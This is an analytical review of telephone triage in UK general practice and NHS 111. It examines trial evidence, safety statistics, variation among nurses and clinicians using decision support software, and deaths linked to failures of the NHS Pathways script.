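Nurses in Wiltshire took over evening and weekend calls. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of daytime triage called ESTEEM. It included 20,990 patients who phoned one of 42 English practices to ask for a same-day appointment with a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to nurse triage with decision support software, triage by a doctor, or its usual way of booking appointments. Receptionists were told to leave out patients seeking emergency care.

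| | Nurse triage | Doctor triage | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient over 28 days | 2.81 | 2.65 | 1.91 |
| Cost per patient over 28 days | £75.68 | £75.21 | £75.41 |
| Deaths within seven days | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Patients with an emergency admission within seven days | 69 | 59 | 52 |
| Patients with an emergency department visit within 28 days | 156 | 171 | 166 |

After adjustment, nurse triage raised the number of contacts by 48% and doctor triage raised it by 33%. Most of the increase was the triage call, which counts as a contact. Excluding those calls, patients in the nurse group had about 1.9 contacts each, the same as under usual care, and those in the doctor group had about 1.7. On average, nurse triage therefore added a phone call without reducing later contacts. But it shifted some work from doctors to nurses, and face-to-face consultations with doctors fell by 20%.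 Patients in the nurse group were also less satisfied than patients in the other two groups.

Independent reviewers judged that none of the eight deaths was related to the trial. Patients in the nurse group had 31% higher odds of an emergency admission than those under usual care, but the plausible range was from 17% lower to about twice as high. Campbell and colleagues had not planned the trial to be large enough to test safety, and they say they cannot rule out differences between the groups. ESTEEM is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the Wiltshire trial, despite being larger and more recent.

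The two trials differ on workload partly because they compared nurses with different alternatives. In Wiltshire, doctors working without nurses had dealt with half their calls by phone, so the nurses often replaced one telephone conversation with another. In ESTEEM, the patients wanted an appointment, and most still got one after speaking to the nurse. The Wiltshire researchers also did not count visits to the patient's own doctor the next morning, so they could have missed some work that triage postponed. Bunn and colleagues found two earlier studies in which immediate visits fell but return consultations rose, and they suspect that triage sometimes only delays a visit.

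### How triage can be 97% safe and 46% safe

Trials with a comparison group are rare, and most evidence on safety comes from studies that judge whether each call went well. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers and colleagues, 2011) pooled such studies to get the 97%, 89% and 46% safety figures quoted in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. The 97% covers ten studies of all kinds of real patients (4,934 contacts), the 89% covers five studies of real patients with highly urgent problems (1,266 contacts), and the 46% covers ten studies in which people posed as patients with urgent problems who needed direct referral.

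"Safe" here means the triager did not underestimate the urgency. Needless referrals count as safe, so a nurse who sent every caller to hospital would score 100%.

The highest and lowest figures could describe the same triage line. Suppose 1,000 people call and 55 of them are at high risk. If the line handles only 46% of those 55 safely, it makes about 30 dangerous errors. If it handles all the other 945 callers safely, 97% of its calls are safe overall.

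Urgency does not explain the gap between 89% safety with real patients and 46% with simulated ones, because both figures are for urgent cases. Researchers who use simulated patients fix the right answer in advance, so any departure from it counts as an error. With real patients, experts usually review the call afterwards and may accept several decisions as reasonable. Some real emergencies are also obvious, and a frightened caller may volunteer a fact that an actor reveals only when asked. Safe performance ranged from 9% to 100% across the ten studies of simulated patients, six of which took place in emergency departments or urgent care centres rather than on out-of-hours lines. One study of urgent real patients found 70% of contacts unsafe, and leaving it out raises the average for safe contacts from 89% to 93%.

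The 97% figure is the least useful for an escalation rule, because missing every high-risk caller in this example would lower it only to 94.5%. The 89% figure better indicates how often triage lines handle real emergencies safely. But the simulated cases are the better model for testing a rule, because the danger in them is not obvious and the right answer is known.

The Wiltshire trial found a slightly lower death rate in the periods when nurses triaged calls, but the difference was not significant. The review misreports this one result, giving a significantly higher death rate for the patients whom nurses triaged.

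### The fact that callers revealed only when asked

In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, the simulated Dutch study, staff asked only 21% of the obligatory questions. Actors presented seven cases in 357 calls. The missed questions mattered because six of the cases formed pairs that were identical except for one answer, which determined whether the patient needed to be seen the same evening or could stay at home.

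| Complaint | Fact that changed the right outcome | Correct outcome without the fact | Correct outcome with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of antimalarial drugs | 94% | 22% |
| Vomiting five-year-old | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |

Staff handled most of these callers the same way whether or not the fact was present. Across all calls, they judged urgency correctly in 58%, underestimated it in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. Their score was barely better than the 57% they would have achieved by telling every caller to stay at home, since four of the seven cases called for self-care.

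Asking more questions did not ensure the right outcome. Staff at one centre asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, but reached the right outcome in only 52% of calls. Some staff got the crucial answer but misjudged it. On a Friday evening, one told a caller with a nosebleed and bruises to see a doctor the following week because there might be something wrong with their blood. Doctors made similar mistakes. In six calls about fever, a general practitioner phoned back a patient who had mentioned taking an antimalarial drug, and in four of them advised self-care. A rule that makes the crucial question compulsory must therefore also state what to do when the answer is yes.

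Safety-netting could have limited the harm, but staff gave only 40% of the agreed advice on home care and when to call back. For adults with a fever, they gave 26%, even though some of those callers might have had malaria. The worst staff gave no such advice.

The researchers left out cases that needed immediate care, and they cite earlier work in which triagers responded very accurately to highly urgent calls. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these centres would handle a heart attack. They are more relevant to conditions that sound minor until someone asks the right question. Digital Health, a trade publication, reported a call for triage services to publish their protocols online so that patients could follow them too.

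### The same calls, different nurses

Decision support software is expected to make nurses more consistent. O'Cathain, Webber and colleagues (2003), in *NHS Direct*, compared four programs that England's NHS Direct line briefly used at the same time. A researcher read the same 119 cases to four experienced nurses, each using a different program. The cases came from real ambulance calls with the lowest priority. Earlier research had already classified nearly all of them by whether the patient needed to go to an emergency department, and sensitivity and specificity in this study refer to the need for an emergency department.

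| Program | Sent to hospital | Told to look after themselves | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS | 69% | 18% | 70% | 33% |
| Personal Health Adviser | 50% | 16% | 51% | 52% |
| Centramax | 76% | 9% | 78% | 33% |
| NHS Clinical Assessment System | 47% | 29% | 49% | 59% |

The nurses' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.375. Their accuracy was worse than the separate columns suggest. Sending callers to hospital at random would give a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 100%, and these four pairs add up to between 103% and 111%. The nurses differed mainly in how cautious they were, and none was very good at telling which of these patients needed a hospital. But the cases were hard, because ambulance dispatchers had already removed the more urgent calls.

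Only one nurse used each program, so the researchers could not separate the software's effect from the nurse's. TAS left the final choice to the nurse, while two other programs indicated an outcome that the nurse could override. A later Danish comparison, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, included nurses who had to use software and doctors who worked without it.

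*Do different types of nurses give different triage decisions in NHS Direct?* (O'Cathain, Nicholl and colleagues, 2004) examined 60,794 real calls handled by 296 nurses. Nurses with more than 20 years' clinical experience advised self-care in 42% of calls, compared with 36% for those with less than ten. The self-care rate also varied by program, from 31% to 44%. Whether a nurse had worked in hospitals or in the community made no apparent difference. After interviewing nurses, the researchers suggested that attitudes to risk might explain some of the remaining variation. Clinicians who take calls passed on by NHS Direct's successor, NHS 111, also differ in their decisions.

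Nurses may disagree most about cases of intermediate urgency. Lambell, Cooper and colleagues (2003), in *An audit of paediatric fever in NHS Direct*, gave three cases of feverish children to 100 nurses. For one child, 80% of the nurses advised self-care, and for another, 88% advised urgent care. For the third, the most common advice was a routine appointment with a doctor, which only 51% chose. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, though it would make sense for nurses to agree more on clear cases than on borderline ones.

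The ESTEEM nurses all used the same program and had the same training in it, but their recommendations also varied. *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status* (Varley, Warren and colleagues, 2016) reports that the nurses recommended further contact with the practice for 86% of patients overall, with individual nurses ranging from 63% to 100%. After adjustment, the rate was 66% for nurse practitioners, who have more advanced training, and 90% for practice nurses. Nurses who felt less prepared for triage recommended follow-up more often. The study had no record of what patients said in the calls, so it could not show whether the cautious nurses or the confident ones were right.

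These nurses had to open the software for every call but did not have to follow its advice. Murdoch (2016), in *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*, describes ESTEEM staff who reinterpreted scripts, departed from procedures and had difficulty completing the software. At NHS Direct, 24 nurses interviewed for *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* described the program as a safety net and said they relied on it more when they lacked relevant clinical knowledge. A program's influence could therefore range from strong to very slight, depending on the call.

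*Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors*, a systematic review, describes a Belgian study of SALOMON, a program with 53 protocols. The nurses' urgency levels matched those set by a team of medical experts in 93.4% of cases just after training and 98.5% three to six months later. The Belgian researchers called the system very safe, but agreement with experts shows only that nurses applied the protocols as intended. If a protocol sets too low an urgency for a dangerous symptom, every nurse who follows it will make the same mistake.

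## NHS 111: a script read by staff without clinical training

Nurses can usually override a protocol's result, at least to make it more urgent. On England's NHS 111 line, staff without clinical training triage callers first, reading questions from a decision support program called NHS Pathways. The line received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Clinicians assessed 45% of the calls that staff triaged. For the other 55%, the outcome depended on the written questions and on how a lay adviser understood the answers.

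NHS Pathways dates from 2005. All NHS 111 services and half of England's ambulance services use it, according to its instructions for use, NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*. Nurses, paramedics and doctors with emergency care experience write the questions. The NHS 111 Online website uses the same algorithm.

### From breathing to the body map

NHS Digital's *How it works* describes three modules. In Module 0, the adviser checks whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and whether they are choking or having a fit. There is also a quick route for callers who declare a serious condition themselves, such as a heart attack, a stroke, a severe allergic reaction or a blood sugar problem, because, according to NHS Digital, callers who name a well-known condition are often right.

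Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content gives its nurses nearly the opposite instruction: distrust a caller's own diagnosis unless the description fits. Both rules make sense, because a caller who mistakenly reports a heart attack causes the service to send an ambulance unnecessarily, while a patient may go without care if the nurse believes a caller who mistakenly reports a cold.

A serious enough answer in Module 0 triggers an ambulance, and the adviser asks nothing more. Otherwise, the adviser moves on to Module 1 to look for life-threatening conditions that Module 0 doesn't rule out. This module opens with a body map, a picture of a body that matches the patient's age and sex. The adviser uses the caller's main or worst symptom to choose a pathway for the affected part of the body. As in the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, the most serious questions come first, so a long call usually means a milder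 problem.

### When a lay adviser hands over

Suppose the father of the three-year-old calls 111 and cannot say whether the fever, vomiting or rash is worst. A nurse using the Schmitt-Thompson protocols would decide which symptom was most serious. A lay adviser should ask a clinician instead, because NHS Pathways does not leave that decision to someone without clinical training.

Other calls go to a clinician because they become too complex for the adviser to triage safely. This condition is much less explicit than the first. The adviser has to recognise the complexity, and someone without clinical training may not know which details make a case complex.

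Only trained in-house clinicians can open Module 2. They use it to check a lay adviser's assessment or take it further. They can also advise the lay adviser without taking over the call. Under the instructions for use, clinicians are expected to apply their own knowledge and not rely solely on the program's output.

Many callers also go through a second triage. The lay adviser passes the call to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, phones the patient back and starts again, often with different software. About half of calls went on to an urgent care provider in 2018–19, according to national figures cited by Sexton and colleagues. Lay advisers sent 24% directly to emergency care and 8% to services such as a general practice or pharmacy, and advised 15% to look after themselves. In June 2026, 11.5% of triaged calls went to the ambulance service, and staff recommended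 an emergency treatment centre in another 15.0% (NHS England, 2026).

This two-step triage saves clinicians' time but takes up more of the patient's. In interviews by Sexton and colleagues, patients and carers complained about waiting for the second call and having to repeat their story. A handover also fails to protect the patient if the receiving service doesn't accept it. In one case from the interviews, a nurse referred a woman to the ambulance service, which sent her back to the start of NHS 111. She later needed admission to hospital.

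### Six weeks of training, then monthly audits

*NHS 111 Health Advisor's Journey* (2025), a recruitment leaflet from Practice Plus Group, a company that runs 111 services, describes a six-week course. Trainees take two written assessments and then role-play calls with a trainer. They must pass to keep the job, and they may resit once. At another provider, IC24 (2023), the core module takes three weeks at 37.5 hours a week. The nurses in the Wiltshire trial also trained for six weeks, but they were already experienced when they started.

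NHS Digital's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* requires advisers who have passed the course to undergo further assessments on live calls before they work alone.

A provider needs a licence to use NHS Pathways, and the licence sets training and operating requirements. Companies whose IT systems contain the program need their own licence. That licence requires them to send data from each triage to the NHS in real time, according to NHS Digital's *Urgent and Emergency Care Continuous Quality Improvement API* (last edited April 2026). Managers can use the data to see how long each adviser's calls last, where the adviser refers patients and how often the adviser transfers calls to clinicians.

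NHS Pathways is also a medical device under British law, and NHS England is its manufacturer. Its instructions, last edited in July 2024, put it in Class 1, the lowest risk class, and list the standards its designers followed for quality management, risk management and software development. None of this shows how accurately the program triages patients.

Auditors also regularly review every adviser's calls. *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025) sets out the rules at one provider, the South East Coast Ambulance Service. Auditors normally review six calls a month, five of them live, from each adviser who is new, works part-time or whose work has caused concern. They review three, two of them live, from each adviser who performs consistently well. The policy treats 200 calls a month as the line between part-time and full-time work, so three calls are at most 1.5% of a full-time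 adviser's monthly total.

The pass mark for a recorded call is 86%. When a call fails, the auditor grades the risk as low, medium or high, and a high-risk failure goes to a senior manager immediately. If an auditor listening live hears something that puts the patient in imminent danger, they must step in and, if necessary, take over the call. In some months, the auditors pick calls about a single condition, such as chest pain.

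The auditors are checked too. They compare their marking once a quarter, and an adviser who disputes a failed audit can appeal. Two independent auditors then mark the call again. The result stands if the new score is within ten marks of the original score and on the same side of the pass mark.

A written script makes this kind of audit much easier, because the auditor can compare what the adviser said with the questions on the screen. As with the Belgian program SALOMON, though, correct use does not show that the questions are adequate. The service's failures over sepsis and COVID-19 raise the same concern.

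### The same calls, triaged twice

Because so many patients go through both steps, researchers can compare lay advisers with clinicians on the same calls. Sexton and colleagues did this for 98,946 calls to three urgent care providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. A lay adviser triaged each call with NHS Pathways, and then one of 253 clinicians, typically nurses, triaged it again with a program called Odyssey. Within 24 hours of the second triage, 21% of patients had gone to an emergency department, been admitted to hospital or both.

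The table shows how well each group's urgency levels predicted a visit to an emergency department. The two-hour figures are calculated from the counts in the study.

| | Lay advisers with NHS Pathways | Clinicians with Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity, care within two hours | 77.9% | 49.0% |
| Specificity, care within two hours | 30.4% | 86.5% |
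| Specificity, care within one hour | 65.4% | 97.7% |

The abstract's main conclusion, that lay triage is more sensitive and clinician triage more specific, holds at every cut-off the researchers tried. Clinicians could produce this pattern just by being less cautious, so it helps to compare the two groups at a similar sensitivity. The lay advisers' one-hour level included about 47% of the patients who later went to an emergency department, with a specificity of 65.4%. The clinicians' two-hour level included 49%, with a specificity of 86.5%. By this measure, the clinicians were also better at distinguishing patients who later went to an emergency department from those who did not.

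But the lay advisers did better with the sickest patients. On arrival, emergency departments rated 3,003 patients as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. Lay advisers had put 52.5% of them in the one-hour level, while clinicians had put only 23.2% in that level or higher. Clinicians had told 493 of these patients (16.4%) that they could wait longer than six hours, but lay advisers had given only 159 such a low urgency.

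Hospitals also admitted nearly 1,500 patients whom clinicians had rated as able to wait more than six hours. They made up about 1.5% of all the calls but 18.6% of the admissions. Many may not have been very ill, since 63% went home within a day and a few had come in for planned treatment.

### The clinician had the last word

Callers heard the clinician's advice last, and that advice affects whether they go to hospital. Suppose a lay adviser rates a child's cough as urgent, and a nurse then persuades the mother to wait until morning. If she stays at home, the study counts a false alarm for the adviser and a correct decision for the nurse. If the adviser instead rates the cough as minor and the nurse sends the child to hospital, the visit counts as a miss for the adviser and a success for the nurse, even if doctors there find nothing wrong.

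This probably happened in some calls. One woman told interviewers that a nurse had calmed her so much that she decided not to go to an emergency department.

Admissions should be less affected by the advice callers received, because a hospital doctor decides whom to admit, though the patient still has to get there. At the two-hour level, sensitivity and specificity for emergency visits add up to 108% for lay advisers and 135% for clinicians, where chance would give 100%. For admissions, the totals are 112% and 127%. The clinicians' lead therefore falls from 27 points to about 15, as one would expect if their advice had influenced who went to the emergency department.

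The sample also contains only calls that lay advisers had passed on. It leaves out patients they had already called an ambulance for or advised to look after themselves. Those calls may have been the easiest to judge, and including them could raise both the sensitivity and specificity of lay triage. The 65.4% specificity therefore does not apply to NHS 111 as a whole.

A lay adviser's urgency level could mean, for example, that the patient should contact a primary care service within six hours, not that they needed a hospital. The two groups also used different software, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from clinical training and how much from Odyssey.

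It is harder to dispute that the first step is cautious. Lay advisers rated 71% of these calls as needing care within two hours, more than three times the share of patients who went to hospital at all. Sexton and colleagues conclude that lay advisers should not triage calls without a clinician to support them.

### Downgrades, upgrades and the clinician on duty

In an earlier analysis of the same 98,946 calls, *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians downgraded 74% of calls, upgraded 12% and left 15% at the same level. Clinicians downgraded 92% of the calls that lay advisers had put in the one-hour level, and moved 17% of them down to self-care.

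Some of this downgrading was inevitable, because one hour was the most urgent level that lay advisers had given any of these calls, so clinicians had far more room to lower the urgency than to raise it. The opposite was true of the few calls that advisers had rated as suitable for self-care, and clinicians upgraded 63% of them.

The upgrades are more worrying for patient safety. Of 11,263 calls in which lay advisers had recommended care within 24 hours, clinicians upgraded 1,055 (9%) to care within two hours. Calls about chest pain and breathlessness had the highest odds of an upgrade. Even a cautious script can evidently underrate the urgency of some complaints that sound dangerous, although an upgrade shows only that a clinician disagreed with the recommendation, and the patient may not have been in danger.

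Lowering the protocol's disposition is therefore most of what the second clinician does at NHS 111, whereas a nurse on a Schmitt-Thompson line should almost never do it. This lets the first assessment be very cautious without sending everyone to hospital, but a patient's safety then depends on whether the downgrade was right.

The outcome also depends a good deal on which clinician phones back. Among the middle half of clinicians, the share of calls given an urgent outcome, meaning care within six hours, ranged from 38% to 70%. Sexton and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex and symptom and for other features of the call, then compared clinicians at the two ends of the middle 95%. They estimated that the odds of an urgent outcome were 55 times higher with clinicians at the top of that range than with those at the bottom. If a typical clinician had a 55% chance of rating a particular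 call as urgent, one at the bottom would have about a 14% chance and one at the top about a 90% chance.

The later study found similar variation in possible errors. The odds that a hospital would admit a patient whom the clinician had rated as non-urgent varied 16-fold over the same range of clinicians and were 5.6 times higher at one provider than at another. Patients' symptoms and age made much less difference.

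All these clinicians used the same program, so software that leaves the final choice to its user does not make users agree. The records did not include each clinician's level of experience. Providers may also have given some clinicians harder calls in ways that the adjustment missed, though that seems unlikely to explain a 55-fold difference.

Clinicians may also have used the program differently from one another. The odds of a possible error were 66% higher in calls that lasted under five minutes than in those of 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have skipped some questions in the short calls. The odds were also 71% higher between midnight and 6 a.m. than in the afternoon. A provider could monitor short calls and overnight calls, or require clinicians to finish the essential questions before choosing a low urgency.

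Neither study measured how much lay advisers differed from one another. People who have to follow a script probably differ less, but these data cannot confirm it.

### Calls about children

*Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 972,221 calls about children under 16 in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. A clinician took part in 26.5% of the calls. These clinicians were mainly paramedics and nurses and, unlike lay advisers, could depart from the algorithm.

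| Outcome of the call | Lay adviser only | Clinician involved |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 0.9% | 31% |
| Primary care | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Ambulance | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Caller ended the call early | 11% | 12% |

Lewis and colleagues write that clinicians were 45 times as likely to recommend care at home, but that figure is an odds ratio. The proportion of cases in which they recommended it was about 33 times as high. This large difference doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians and lay advisers would have treated the same child so differently. If lay advisers tended to pass on the children who might be able to stay at home, few of those children would remain in the lay-only group.

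When a clinician had recommended care at home, the odds that a child went to an emergency department within 48 hours were 36% lower than when a lay adviser had. The children who went anyway were about as likely to need admission in both groups. The odds of a later admission within seven days were also about 30% lower after a clinician's advice to stay at home. These results show no sign that clinicians kept many more children at home by overlooking serious illness, although the comparison was not randomised.

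The data on emergency referrals support the same conclusion. Among children who followed advice to go to an emergency department, those advised by a clinician had 20% higher odds of admission. Lewis and colleagues mention earlier research in which general practitioners reviewed NHS 111 advice to go to an emergency department and downgraded it in 73% of cases.

### What callers do with the advice

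Accurate triage helps only if the caller acts on it. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) followed 3.6 million calls about adults in the same region. Of the patients whom staff advised to go to an emergency department, 68.6% attended a major one within 48 hours. Some of the others may have gone to a minor injuries unit, because the study did not count those visits.

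The study also found that 18.2% of adults in the self-care group went to an emergency department. Many of them had probably not ignored advice to stay at home, because the group includes callers who hung up before they received any recommendation. The later study of children counted those callers separately. Only 2.7% of children went to an emergency department after advice to stay at home, compared with 29% after a caller had ended the call early. Combining the two groups gives 17%, close to the figure for adults.

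*To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) found that patients in London followed NHS 111's advice in only 49% of 759,138 cases. The study counted advice as followed only if the next service the patient used was the recommended one. Patients followed the advice in 81% of cases when told to look after themselves, 67% when NHS 111 arranged an ambulance, 43% when sent to an emergency department and 35% when sent to primary care.

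The last figure is almost certainly too low. The data covered out-of-hours doctors but not ordinary daytime surgeries, so a woman who saw her own doctor the next morning would count as having ignored the advice. Excluding cases where the advice was to use primary care raises the overall rate from 49% to 67%. The advice was also missing from the records in two thirds of all cases, and those callers may have behaved differently.

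Some callers may want to follow the advice but be unable to get an appointment. In the Yorkshire study of adults, 15.1% of patients told to contact primary care within an hour went to an emergency department, compared with 3.4% of those told to do so within 24 hours. The first group was probably sicker, and a doctor may have sent some of them on to hospital. But Lewis and colleagues also suspect that there were too few urgent appointments.

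## Two failures of NHS 111 and how its questions are revised

Studies of thousands of calls can estimate how often NHS 111 underestimates an illness, but they rarely show why a particular call went wrong. Investigators have looked for the reasons in calls from patients who later died. In some, NHS Pathways had no question about the symptom that mattered. In others, it had the right question, but the adviser never reached it, asked it badly or misjudged the answer. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, no questions had been written for it.

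### William Mead

William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died on 14 December 2014 of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Family doctors had seen him several times without recognising how serious his chest infection was. His mother, Melissa, called 111 the day before he died because he had been vomiting, according to RCNi's *Mother of baby who died of sepsis*. She recalls in The Independent's *Baby William's fate was sealed* being told that he needed no emergency treatment and that someone would ring back within six hours. A doctor rang after three hours. William was asleep by then, and the doctor thought it best to let him sleep, according to MDDUS's *An urgent diagnosis*. His mother found him not breathing the next morning.

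NHS England published its investigation in January 2016. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th January 2016* (2016), the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that the 111 questions had limited sensitivity to the red flags for sepsis. One of these was a sudden drop in temperature, according to Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions*. Most feverish children cool down as they recover, so it is hard to write a question that identifies the few who are getting worse.

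BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* reports that the investigators also thought a clinician would probably have realised from William's cries that he needed urgent care. A nurse using the Schmitt-Thompson protocols could have acted on that sound alone. Hunt said NHS 111 advisers learned not to deviate from their script. The investigators' report recommended training advisers to probe further, recognise complex calls and involve a clinician sooner.

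A clinician might still have missed the sepsis, since the doctor who rang back did. An expert witness told the inquest that neither 111 nor the doctor had acted on the change in temperature, according to BBC News' *William Mead's death 'could have been avoided'*. But William was asleep during the doctor's call, so the doctor could not hear him cry. The doctor also could not see his medical records.

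Hunt did not tell Parliament which questions the adviser had asked. He said the investigators found no direct serious failings by individuals, so they mainly criticized the script and the training.

NHS England delayed Release 11, the next version of the program, to add new questions and rules, and began introducing it on 9 May 2016. NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) lists three changes.

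| Age | What the caller reports | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns, infants and toddlers | Severely ill, with cold extremities | New question in the relevant pathways |
| Under 1 | Cool, cold or clammy, with no other symptoms | At least an emergency department within an hour |
| Between 1 and 5 | Confused | Clearer guidance for the adviser, and at least urgent primary care within two hours |

The second and third changes set a minimum urgency. William had already turned one, so the strictest rule would not have applied to him. None of the three changes refers to a temperature that has fallen. The new question about cold hands or feet might have identified his illness, but only if his were cold when his mother called.

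NHS England also planned to send more calls to clinicians, to have advisers check that callers thought the disposition was reasonable, and to look into asking about recent contact with the NHS. Asking about recent contact could have mattered for William, who had seen family doctors six times in the months before he died.

The new question left a gap for older children. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of Future Deaths* (2019) summarises the concerns a coroner reported in 2019 about the death of a boy called Sebastian Hibberd. When the inquest ended, NHS Pathways still had no question about cold hands and feet for children over five. It had one about green vomit, but advisers reached it only if the child had been in severe pain for more than four hours.

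### When the right question was already there

Mia Clarke, aged 14 months, died of sepsis in January 2019. The evening before, a 111 call handler asked her father whether she was "limp or floppy", and he answered "pretty, pretty floppy". The ambulance service accepted that this answer should have brought a Category 2 ambulance, the second-highest priority, without further questions. Instead, the call handler asked whether Mia was floppy like a ragdoll and added an explanation of her own. This account comes from 1COR's *Jim Duffy represents parents of baby who died following NHS 111 error* (2023), a notice from the chambers of the family's barrister.

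The Mead investigators had wanted advisers to probe more. Probing helps when an answer is vague, but Mia's case shows that probing after a clear yes to a red-flag question gives the caller a chance to take the answer back. A script could avoid this by telling advisers to act on a yes at once and to probe only when the answer is no or uncertain.

In July 2024, Oliver Shelley died after a call in which the adviser never reached the right question. When his family said he might have meningitis, the adviser asked a senior colleague, also not a clinician, whether there was a meningitis pathway. The adviser then put the call in the queue for a clinician because no single symptom stood out as the main one. A coroner was concerned that the program had no sepsis pathway. NHS England (2026) replied that the relevant questions appear in over 100 pathways, so that an adviser can find sepsis without suspecting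 it. If the adviser had chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache, the next questions would have led to a Category 2 ambulance.

Spreading the questions this widely is sensible because few callers will name sepsis themselves, but the questions help only once the adviser has chosen a pathway. In Oliver's case, the adviser was right to hand the call to a clinician, but this could protect him only if the clinician responded quickly. The local ambulance service found that calls handed over this way could wait too long. It now tells staff to involve a clinician earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear, and uses new software to move higher-risk patients up the queue.

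NHS England gives advisers one countable trigger for seeking help, which is three "not sure" answers in a call. Other triggers depend on the adviser's judgment. In another child's case, an adviser arranged an emergency call back from a doctor. NHS England (2025) agreed with the local ambulance service that the adviser should have sought a clinician immediately because of the boy's audible breathing and his father's description. Counting uncertain answers might not help in a case like this or William's, where the warning was a sound on the line.

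### A COVID-19 line built for influenza

In March 2020, the NHS opened a separate line for people with symptoms of COVID-19, which callers reached by dialling 111 and choosing it from a recorded menu. England's national healthcare safety investigators (HSSIB) examined the line in a 2022 report, *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*. The NHS had set it up in just under a week, using dormant contracts for an influenza pandemic, and quickly recruited nearly 6,000 advisers. The UK Health Security Agency told the investigators that "no one thought it wouldn't be flu." Under the influenza plan, the phone line would have been used to decide who should collect antiviral drugs.

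The new advisers worked through a short assessment instead of learning to use NHS Pathways. They used a paper booklet at first, and later the online version that the public could use at home. An expert group on respiratory viruses decided the assessment's content. It could end in advice to stay at home, a transfer to the main 111 service, or no further action for callers with neither a cough nor a high temperature. Callers reached a clinician only if they said they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities.

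The separate line's assessment had no question about other illnesses, although doctors already suspected that diabetes made COVID-19 more dangerous. A man with diabetes who could still manage some of his usual activities would get the same advice as a healthy 20-year-old. The main 111 script gained a question about diabetes, heart disease and lung disease on 13 March, but nobody added it to that assessment.

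The investigators examined the cases of four men who called 111 and later died. Three had diabetes and one had multiple sclerosis. The missing question cannot fully explain their deaths, because most of their calls went to the main service, which should have taken their other illnesses into account, although their families insisted that they had chosen the COVID-19 option. Clinicians also spoke to the three men with diabetes and advised them to stay at home.

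One of them, Ali, was 66. On his third call, the adviser's questions led to an ambulance request. A release ten days earlier had let providers send lower-priority ambulance requests to a clinician for checking, and the clinician who rang Ali decided he could stay at home. He collapsed later that day and died. The script's result was more cautious than the clinician's decision, as is often the case on NHS 111, and the downgrade was wrong.

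Part of the problem was that patients had to judge their own breathing. A clinician asked another of the men, Dr C, whether he had to fight for breath. He replied that his breathing was sometimes laboured but that he would not describe it as a fight, and the clinician recorded "No difficulties in breathing". Doctors later learned that some COVID-19 patients had dangerously low oxygen without feeling breathless. For those patients, an honest answer to a well-worded question would still have been falsely reassuring. After the first wave, the NHS introduced home oxygen monitors, which gave clinicians a measurement to use.

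The advice at the end of a call changed too. Advisers on the main service had told callers that the problem could "be safely looked after at home". From 30 March they said, "In the current situation, the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home." The NHS said in its release note that more people would need to stay at home as the situation escalated. HSSIB warns that such language may have deterred very ill people from calling back, which would defeat the purpose of safety-netting. Two days after the wording changed, another release gave advisers a list of symptoms for callers to watch for.

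Better questions would not have helped everyone. The service received about 3 million calls in March 2020 and answered only around half.

On 11 May, the main service went back to assessing people with possible COVID-19 through its ordinary symptom pathways, with some questions added. Advisers could then check for other causes of chest pain or breathlessness in the same call.

### From a logged fault to a new release

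The companies and ambulance services that run the lines report suspected faults in a shared log. The team that maintains the program, also called NHS Pathways, describes the process on a page last edited in June 2024. Providers enter incidents, near misses, suggestions and coroners' reports, and can read each other's entries. The most urgent category covers cases with a high risk of death or serious harm where the program may be a root cause and a solution is needed within 24 hours.

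At least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discuss each entry. If they see a need for change, the team reviews triage data and research and may consult outside experts. It also considers whether callers will understand a new question, how much time it will add to calls and how it will affect ambulance waits. Staff then check the logic and wording and test the change on invented scenarios. A few providers use the new version on live calls before the rest do.

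Live testing can reveal a confusing question or a jump in ambulance requests. It is much less likely to show whether a new question catches more cases of sepsis, because a short trial will include few of them.

A group of senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges oversees the content. RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* lists the Royal College of General Practitioners as the group's host, but the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges has since taken over that role. The group's past work includes changes to how the program identifies strokes.

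New releases normally come out about every 12 weeks, and advisers and clinicians must complete training for each one. For example, Release 50.2.0 reached providers on 22 December 2025 and changed the triage of people who are being strangled or suffocating (NHS Pathways, 2025). Five months before William Mead died, *NHS 111 Quality and Safety Report* (Durkin, 2014) found that infrequent meetings and a lack of resources were limiting the team's ability to respond promptly to problems. Many of the team's posts had been vacant over the previous year.

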